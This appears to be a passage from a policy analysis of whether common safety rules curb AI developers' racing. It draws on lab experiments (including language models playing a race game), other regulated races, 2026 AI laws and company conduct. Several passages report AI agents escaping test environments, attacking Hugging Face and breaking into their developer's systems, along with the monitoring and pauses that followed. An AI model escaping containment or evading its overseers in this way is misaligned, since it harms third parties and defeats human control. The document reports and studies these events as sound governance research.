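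The results from METR and Epoch AI are compatible. AI can double a company's pace by doing the routine work while people choose the direction, but the parts that AI can't speed up would then limit further gains. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20 percent at their old pace, research would go only five times as fast. Computing power could be another limit, since however quickly an agent can think of experiments, it needs chips to run them.

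Forecasts differ mainly over whether these limits will hold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a simple extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) makes the skeptic's case. AISI says progress could slow down or speed up. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says experts at a July 2025 workshop also disagreed about how far automation could go.

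Better tests may not settle the question soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Even a developer may misjudge its own models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

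### The prize that developers believe in

A developer decides how fast to move based on the prize it expects, which may be much larger than the one it will get. Suppose an ordinary lead of a few weeks is worth $1 billion and a decisive one $1 trillion. A developer that sees a 1 percent chance that its next lead will be decisive should value that lead at about $11 billion, and one that sees a 10 percent chance should value it at about $101 billion. Evidence that past leads lasted only weeks may not change this estimate much, because the developer expects automated research to make the next lead different.

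This belief seems to be common. The introduction to Naam's essay describes a widespread belief in a "fast takeoff" among AI researchers and entrepreneurs. In *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that AI can already automate a major component of AI research. But companies that need investors have a reason to overstate the prize, so their conduct is better evidence than their statements.

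AI developers' spending also suggests that they think the reward is large. Korinek and Vipra observe that platform companies once accepted years of losses because each hoped to end up with the monopoly, and they take the number of companies entering AI as a sign that many expect large rewards. Gan infers that Anthropic turns away paying customers to keep chips for research, which would fit a belief that progress is worth more than current sales. Anthropic could hold that belief without expecting a decisive breakthrough, since better models also bring in more customers later.

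METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This suggests that Anthropic thinks its knowledge gives it a lead worth protecting, and that rivals could catch up faster if they had it. It needn't mean that Anthropic expects to win everything, since any company guards its trade secrets.

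Developers may also race out of fear. Choi and colleagues note that people often attribute the boom in AI investment to a fear of missing out. Even a developer that expects only a modest reward from being first may hurry if it thinks a rival could use a decisive lead to put it out of business.

### What the range of prizes means for a safety floor

On current evidence, the reward for being first could be anything from a few weeks of extra sales to lasting control of the market. The rewards measured so far are near the low end. Leads on public tests are short-lived, rivals' models are close substitutes, and no company has turned faster research into a lasting public lead. The high end depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. That loop exists, but no one has yet shown that it can put one developer ahead of the rest.

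If the reward for being first is small, the argument that equal safety costs remove the incentive to race is fairly strong, because the cost of safety is a large part of what developers stand to gain or lose. This is the case in Han and colleagues' model of a race for a distant prize. If the reward is large, a minimum safety standard could still make each model less dangerous, but developers would have almost as much reason to hurry as before. They would also compete largely through internal research, which a test before release doesn't slow.

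Developers can come to expect a larger reward for being first even if the law stays the same. Mowshowitz writes that METR's findings led many people to expect self-improving AI sooner. If developers drew the same conclusion, a safety floor that had been enough to make them careful when they were competing over this year's sales could stop working.

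## What happened in experiments and in other races run under equal rules?

Because nobody can rerun the AI race with a smaller prize or without safety rules, the closest evidence comes from laboratory games and other contests in which every competitor has to follow the same rule.

### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han paid people to play a version of the race that Han and colleagues had modeled. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. The researchers paired each person with a stranger and asked both to act as companies racing to develop a technology.

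In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more points in that round. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

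Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The race lasted nine rounds on average. Over that length, two players who always played safe would earn 59 points each, while two who always played unsafe would average 61 points under the lowest cap, 27 under the middle one and 7 under the highest. But a single unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who always played safe. Even under the 90 percent cap, that one round carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback and raised a player's average from 59 points to about 99.

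From the second round on, people chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time under the 10 percent cap and 56 percent of the time under each of the others. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, would affect the choice, but neither prediction held. The drop from 64 to 56 percent is uncertain because the researchers added the 10 percent group later, and more than two-thirds of its members came from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60 percent group. The drop isn't statistically significant in the regressions that allow for nationality and other personal differences.

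Domingos and Han found the pattern in the paper's title through analyses they had not planned. The next table shows how likely a typical player was to choose unsafe development, calculated from one of their regressions.

| What happened in the previous round | One step behind | Level | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both played safe | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 66% | 69% | 71% |
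| Player unsafe, rival safe | 45% | 47% | 48% |
| Both played unsafe | 54% | 61% | 68% |

The paper's title claims more than the data can support. Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead only when both had just played safe. When both had just played unsafe, which happened more often, the leaders took more risks. The effect in the top row was also statistically significant in only one of the paper's two fullest regressions. And position is confounded with past choices, because a player can get ahead only by playing unsafe more often than the rival.

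There is better evidence that players copied each other. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. The effect is smaller in the regression shown in the table, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

Copying fits the equalization argument, which holds that developers cut corners because their rivals are careless. But when players were level and both had just played safe, they still chose unsafe development 62 percent of the time, so they weren't reacting to a careless move the rival had just made. They may have feared that the rival would cut corners next or wanted the 100 points, and the experiment can't separate these motives.

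### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham and colleagues gave the same game to language models in August 2026. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, close to the human figure of 56 percent, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

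Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 20 percent of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead, 30 percent when it was in the middle and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano did so about 85 percent of the time, whatever its position. When the prompt described the company's executive as strongly inclined to take risks, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, and it chose unsafe development 63 percent of the time as a leader and 50 percent when last. The researchers suspect the pattern reversed because unsafe play puts a model in the lead.

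The prompt affected unsafe play far more than position did. In the models tested this way, switching from the most cautious description of the executive to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent of those about average payoffs. The researchers ran this full check only on that model, so larger ones may have done better. Still, these results are better evidence of how models respond to instructions than of how companies respond to competition.

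### What a test of a safety floor would look like

Neither experiment included a safety floor, and the prize was always 100. A small change to the game would test the equalization argument directly. Only safe players now lose 1 point per round as a safety cost, and an experimenter could deduct the same point from unsafe players. Someone who always played unsafe would then lose 9 points over nine rounds, which is little compared with a prize of 100 but a lot compared with a prize of 10. If the theory is right, the equal deduction should make people play noticeably safer only when the prize is small.

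A fuller test would require players to play safe in at least three of every five rounds and let them spend their earnings on extra steps, as AI developers can spend money on chips. If players mainly fear careless rivals, many should play safe more often than the rule requires and buy few steps. If they mainly want the prize, they should play safe only as often as required and buy more steps, especially when the prize is 100.

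Such a test would need four groups (two prizes, each with and without the floor) and at least 580 people. The difference between the 10 percent group and the others was about a third of a standard deviation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, an experimenter would need roughly 145 people per group, and more because partners influence each other.

### Structural biology

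Scientists racing to work out the shapes of proteins have been under a common rule since the late 1990s, when leading journals and the U.S. National Institutes of Health began requiring them to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive scores every structure on the same measures of quality, such as how fine the detail is and how well the model fits the experimental data. The rule only requires disclosure, so a scientist can comply with a mediocre structure.

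The remaining prize is credit for being first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, find that teams beaten to a protein structure receive 21 percent fewer citations. In an earlier draft, Hill and Stein (2023) stress that these contests are not winner-take-all, because the loser can usually still publish.

Even this modest prize seems to make scientists hurry. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 newly solved protein structures. They used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract, then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

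- The promising proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race between teams.
- Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The main objection is that important proteins may be harder to solve. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each protein, which predicts quality well, the quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. When they compared projects led by the same scientist, the quality gap was about 0.5 standard deviations, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. Their measure of speed is incomplete because it starts when the scientist collects X-ray data and leaves out the months or years spent growing crystals.

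Their best answer to the objection comes from publicly funded structural-genomics groups, which deposit structures in the same archive but aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. If quality fell only because promising proteins are harder to work on, it should fall as steeply for these groups as for everyone else. It falls less steeply, and these groups spend slightly longer on promising proteins than on others. They also have larger teams and work on simpler proteins, among other differences, but it is hard to see why those differences would lead them to spend longer on promising proteins when other scientists hurry.

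Hill and Stein find that follow-up work by later teams eventually recovers most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. An AI developer that rushed a dangerous system might not get a chance to fix it.

### Stock-car racing

NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, made head-and-neck restraints compulsory in October 2001, eight months after Dale Earnhardt died in a crash at the Daytona 500. According to Tedium (2021), the device had been available for nearly a decade. As with hockey helmets, not everyone wore one until a rule required it. The rule gave all drivers the same protection, but still only one could win each race.

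Drivers responded by crashing more, which moved some of the risk to people who weren't wearing the restraint. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, used the new rule as a natural experiment and found more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. They also report, in a passage that Econlib quotes, that the restraint "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury."

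An earlier study, Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), found much the same in NASCAR races from 1972 to 1993, when cars became safer. Racing suits this kind of study because researchers can follow the same drivers on the same tracks. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) reports that accidents rose as the cars improved, but total injuries still fell.

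The blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014) reports on a study by Andrew Maness of 662 races between 1994 and 2013, in which recklessness rose by up to 3.8 percent when driver safety improved by 10 percent. If that means 10 percent fewer injuries per crash and 3.8 percent more crashes, injuries would still fall by about 6.6 percent. The offset may have been larger in Formula One, where *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

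These studies compare races before and after a change, but other things were changing too. NASCAR introduced energy-absorbing barriers and a redesigned car within a few years of the restraint, and Maness's estimate of a 3.6 percent increase in wrecked cars covers all three together. The prize also may not be the only reason racing drivers drive more aggressively in safer cars. Sam Peltzman argued that ordinary motorists, who aren't competing for a trophy, do the same, and economists call this behavior the Peltzman effect.

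The comparison with AI works best for precautions that protect the developer itself. A restraint makes a crash less harmful to the driver, so aggressive driving becomes more attractive. A better way to shut down a misbehaving model might likewise encourage a developer to take more risks, like the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model. A rule that made developers pay for harm to outsiders would discourage such risks.

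### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing, which was competing with Airbus for thousands of orders, answered with the 737 MAX nine months later. Both aircraft had to meet closely matched American and European safety standards, and regulators approved both as changes to existing designs.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered it on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

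In its 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the U.S. House transportation committee put part of the blame on pressure to compete with the A320neo. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it had handed much of the work of checking the aircraft to Boeing employees. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

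Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX had complied with the rules. If so, the common standard failed even though both companies met it; if not, it failed because the regulator relied on Boeing to say whether it had complied. Either way, competition had shifted to matters that the standard left partly to judgment, such as how much pilots needed to know.

This case is limited because it covers a single aircraft. Airbus was in the same race under similar rules, and the A320neo had no such crashes. The 737 was an older design that sat lower to the ground, which made large engines harder to fit. Indonesian investigators also found that poor maintenance and the crew's response contributed to the first crash. Competition probably made the failure more likely, but the comparison with Airbus shows that competition didn't make it inevitable.

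### Drug approval

Drug companies face a stricter rule. They can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective based on clinical trials. They still have plenty to gain from speed. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before the main trials begin. Testing therefore uses up years of patent-protected sales, and the law restores only part of that time.

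Askell and colleagues judge from the industry's overall record, not from an experiment, that regulation, liability and market forces have kept this race from eroding safety. Nobody has measured how safe drugs would be under the same rules with less competition, or with the same competition but only some of these safeguards.

Liability probably gives drug companies some of their incentive to look for problems the FDA didn't ask about. Trials before approval are often too small to reveal dangers that are rare or slow to appear, so a company has to expect to pay for harm the trials miss. Merck began selling its painkiller Vioxx in 1999, five months after regulators approved a rival, Celebrex. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a trial linked the drug to heart attacks and strokes, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits. In this case, the prospect of liability didn't prevent the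 harm.

Companies have also adapted to the gate by changing which drugs they develop. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found that privately funded cancer research favors treatments for advanced disease, which can be tested quickly, over early treatment and prevention, where proof can take many years. Scientific opportunity might explain some of this, but the pattern is weaker in publicly funded trials. The race has therefore left some useful medicines undeveloped, which is a real harm but a different one from selling unsafe drugs.

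Some of the pressure may have reached the regulator instead. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees toward the cost of reviews, and the FDA has worked to deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. The estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed the data. Drugs that are harder to assess may also be more likely to take reviewers until the deadline. But if the finding is even partly right, an approval requirement gives less protection when reviewers are short of time.

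### What the rules left open

Competitors could obey a rule without racing less. Drivers wore their restraints, scientists deposited their structures and drug companies ran their trials. Outsiders could easily check whether they had complied, and those who hadn't could not race, publish in a leading journal or sell their product. In Boeing's case, however, the regulator depended on the company for much of its information. A safety floor for AI that relied on developers' own tests would have the same weakness.

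Competitors then put their effort into whatever the rule didn't cover, and the harm depended on what that was. A few percent more crashes offset only part of the benefit of a device that prevented most serious injuries. A tilt toward quick cancer trials deprived patients of new treatments but didn't make the approved ones more dangerous. But the MAX's safety depended heavily on its software and pilot training, so competition there could undo the protection that the common standard was supposed to give. In AI, the equivalent would be a rule that required certain tests but let developers decide how to use a powerful model inside the company.

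Structural biology provides the best evidence on why competitors rush, because it is the only one of the four cases where some competitors had much less to win under the same rule. Those competitors didn't rush their most promising projects.

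## How have AI developers behaved since common safety rules arrived?

The leading AI developers now have common rules, but the rules are too mild for the developers' conduct to test the equalization argument directly. They require companies to plan, monitor and report, and none sets a level of safety that every model must reach.

| Rule | Legal force | What it requires | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
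| California's SB 53 | Law, in effect since January 2026 | Process and disclosure: a safety plan that the developer writes and must follow, and a report on each new model | No limit; the report can come out on release day |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, signed in December 2025 | Process and disclosure, much as in California | No limit |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Law, with a code of practice on how to comply | Process and disclosure: assessing and reducing risks, security, incident reports | No limit, though assessments take time |
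| U.S. government access before release | Voluntary | Access to new models for up to 30 days | Could delay a release |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Process: monitoring, audits and board oversight | No limit |

### Rules that developers write for themselves

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies in full to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train the largest models. Each must publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and follow it. The company decides which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them. It can also rewrite the plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A breach can cost up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue over it.

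SB 53 required little that the big developers weren't already doing. Legislators acknowledged in its preamble that the major companies already published safety plans, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with one. The main change is that developers can now be fined for breaking their promises.

SB 53 applies the same penalties to every company that breaks a promise but lets each company choose what to promise, so the easiest way to reduce legal risk is to promise less. This puts careful developers at a new disadvantage. A company that promises eight weeks of testing and does seven breaks the law, while one that promises two weeks and does two complies.

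New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, is similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how legislators in both states included mandatory outside evaluation in drafts and later removed it. Illinois has since approved a law that requires it. The EU's requirements cover more models and more kinds of harm, such as large-scale manipulation, than any American state law.

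The federal government relies mostly on cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) criticized the secrecy around the framework in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, and in September a group of advocacy organizations asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A developer that grants access while it is still running its own tests may lose no time.

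On June 12, the government also issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't U.S. citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The directive interfered with sales more than any of the safety rules had, but it applied to only one company, so it didn't equalize costs among developers.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on September 29. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

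In December the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31. They will only "aim" to hold the board meeting by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In Gan's model, an agreement like this leaves the speed of the race unchanged.

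### Promises that depend on rivals

Before any of these American rules took effect, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need special protection. To relax its requirements, it would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the change added little to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

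A developer might want this clause because it fears losing customers to a model with fewer restrictions. It might also think its safeguards protect nobody once a dangerous model is available elsewhere, since a criminal would use that model instead. OpenAI's condition about overall risk fits the second motive better. A strict safety floor would address both motives, because the rival would need comparable safeguards and the clause would never apply. SB 53 can't do this because it lets the rival choose its own safeguards.

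In early 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) reports that Anthropic abandoned its safety guarantee for new models. He quotes the company's explanation that it didn't make sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

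Thomas takes this as proof that competition left Anthropic no choice. He uses the equalization argument to support an industry body with legal powers, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. But Anthropic's complaint, at least as he quotes it, was that its rivals were fast, and minimum safety standards wouldn't stop them from moving ahead quickly. The body he proposes could set minimum testing periods, but these would delay releases rather than research.

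The explanation may also be incomplete. A company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons would still find it convenient to blame its competitors. SB 53 had just made such promises enforceable, so Anthropic had a legal reason to promise less as well as a competitive one. The same law covered its main American rivals at the time, but that evidently didn't reassure Anthropic.

The evidence on testing time is thinner. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, and Thomas attributes the cut to competition. OpenAI was also moving toward automated tests, so some of the time saved may have come from testing faster rather than testing less. It is hard to tell how much safety the company gave up without figures for how many problems the longer reviews caught. The reports date from before SB 53, which sets no minimum testing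 time and so gave OpenAI no reason to reverse the change.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The first dispute over SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company was treating its new coding model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the protections its own framework required at that level. Those protections guard against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research.

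OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company conceded its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The episode shows how much discretion developers keep when they write their own rules. OpenAI chose the threshold, the wording, the test and the interpretation, and a court would have to work through all four before it could find a breach.

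In May, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California and the EU. The company kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that OpenAI (2026) said go beyond the law. The new document commits the company to placing each model in one of three tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

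OpenAI then gave no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). It did assess GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI breached SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

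If the allegation is right, OpenAI neglected the document it wrote to satisfy the law while applying another that it describes as more demanding. Cost is a poor explanation, because assigning a few tiers to a model the company had already tested should cost little. It is more plausible that OpenAI was rushed or confused the two overlapping documents. It may instead have deliberately avoided assigning tiers, because a high tier for loss of control would have committed it to particular precautions at a time when its models were escaping from their test environments.

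California doesn't appear to have fined OpenAI for any of this. In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Three maximum fines would total $3 million. If a few weeks' lead were worth $1 billion, the fines would equal 0.3 percent of that value.

### California's lawsuit

The attorney general did sue OpenAI in November, but over a different matter and mainly under older laws. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then admitted to investigators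 that there had been more than 80.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A cyberattack counts if it causes a catastrophe, such as $1 billion in damage. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, except when a test was designed to provoke that behavior. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exception applies.

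The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This is one side's account, and no court has decided the case. It fits the argument that developers hurry because of the prize, but poor management could produce the same failures without a race.

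The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but it might count every customer whom OpenAI misled. The state's other demands, which could cost far more, include the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations and court orders to stop the practices. An order that restricted how OpenAI tested its models could slow its research.

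### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview

Developers have also held back when no rule required it. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was very good at finding weaknesses in software. In June, it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with extra safeguards.

Concern about misuse is a reasonable explanation, since the delay gave defenders time to repair their software. Anthropic may also have risked little by waiting, like a team with a clear lead in the 2013 model. If no rival was selling a comparable system, few customers would have left in two months.

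Anthropic also had other reasons to limit the release, which left more of its scarce chips for research. A model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell may also have impressed customers and investors. Anthropic lost some sales, but the limited release probably didn't slow it much, because its own staff were using the model for research throughout.

OpenAI handled a similar danger differently in September. *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards two days later, which was also two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. OpenAI had been evaluating Astra since at least August, so the timing may be a coincidence, though it looks like a race.

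### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's restraint affected its research. In August, it paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It was also adding monitoring with an overhead of about 20 percent of computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any reinforcement learning at the frontier. By the time OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, it had cut off live internet access during such training and could stop a model's output within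 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so if monitoring left a fifth less computing power for research, research would go about a tenth slower. Over a year, OpenAI would lose more than five weeks of progress, compared with less than four from the two pauses together. The burden would also be far larger than the 1 percent that Scott Alexander's contacts expected safety laws to add to training costs. A minimum standard that required equivalent monitoring from all developers would equalize a substantial burden.

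OpenAI said its decision to pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company had an obvious reason to accept this, since its agents had broken into its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. A developer whose models attack its own computers has reason to control its models even if it doesn't care about outsiders. In terms of the race models, OpenAI had learned that the hazard to itself was higher than it had thought.

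Legal pressure probably mattered as well. California announced its investigation in September, and OpenAI's second pause began the same month. But the investigation can't explain the August pause unless OpenAI expected it. The company may also have wanted to reassure its staff, some of whom had warned publicly about losing control of AI.

On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. California filed its lawsuit the same day, but OpenAI would have needed more than a day to arrange this with four organizations. No law required the assessments, but the accord committed OpenAI to having an outside auditor or evaluator, so the company may have been complying early rather than going further than it had promised.

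None of this restraint produced an obvious gap in releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 10 weeks after Fable 5.1. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, despite an 11-day pause. The pause may have delayed that model slightly, or it may have affected only models that OpenAI has yet to release.

### Why a strict floor remains untested

This record is consistent with several explanations of why developers race. The equalization argument and the view that developers race for the prize both predict little change under rules that neither set a common level of safety nor shrink the prize. They would predict different results only under a minimum standard that made some developers do much more on safety, but a California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch."

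The record counts against the strongest form of either view. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days without any promise that its rivals would do the same. So competition doesn't rule out restraint, at least for a short time and after a serious scare. It is much harder to say whether a developer would hold back for six months, or before an accident rather than after one.

It's also impossible to say how the companies would have behaved without the rules. SB 53 took effect for all the large developers at once, so there is no similar group to compare them with. Smaller developers have lighter duties, but they aren't at the frontier. Much more capable models, the attack on Hugging Face and a state investigation also came that same year, and any of these could have changed what companies did.

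Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because it publishes a lot and partly because a watchdog and a state have been looking for its failures. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for models in large-scale internal use. Similar lapses at a company under less scrutiny might never have come to light. Restraint is more likely to become known, since companies have every reason to publicize it.

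Companies' support for stricter rules is ambiguous for a similar reason. OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its own incidents show the need for stronger industry-wide standards. It may want to be more careful without falling behind, as the equalization argument supposes. But a company that already pays for expensive monitoring would also gain if the law imposed the same expense on its rivals, even if it had no intention of slowing down.

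Some better evidence is coming. Starting in January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, but it won't name companies, so it won't show which developers were careful. The outside evaluations that Illinois requires may reveal more, especially if they show that companies with similar models take very different precautions. The most useful evidence would be how a developer used its chips and researchers after a rule forced it to become safer, but none of these laws requires companies to publish that.

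## Would limiting speed or shrinking the prize work better?

A safety floor doesn't limit how fast developers work or reduce the reward for finishing first. Governments, or the developers themselves, could address speed or the reward directly by limiting the pace of research, sharing out the reward, requiring developers to publish their discoveries, or charging them for the danger they create.

### A common limit on speed

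In Gan's model of three evenly matched developers, the best common speed rule cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. The best rule that delays the finish by no more than 12 months cuts the risk to 47 percent and limits capability research to 7.7 percent of each developer's computing power.

One developer slowing down alone reduces risk far less than requiring all three to work at the same slow pace. The next table shows how the two rivals respond when one slows down alone, and compares the risk in the two cases.

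| Slower developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if everyone must match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the top row, one developer almost stops, but this achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. The other two still put 35 percent of their computing power into research, and a catastrophe at either of them would ruin all three.

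A common rule avoids this problem, but each developer would still gain by secretly breaking it. If all three obey it, they finish together and each has a one-in-three chance of the prize. Finishing a month early would raise a developer's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, nearly all of it from better odds of winning. At the slowest pace, the extra danger would lower its expected payoff by less than 0.1 percent.

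The violation could also be tiny. According to Gan's equations, a developer could finish a year ahead of the others by raising the share of its computing power used for research from 0.06 percent to about 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33 to 55 percent, and its expected payoff would rise by about a third after allowing for the extra danger. To catch this, an inspector would have to notice that one chip in 500 was doing prohibited research.

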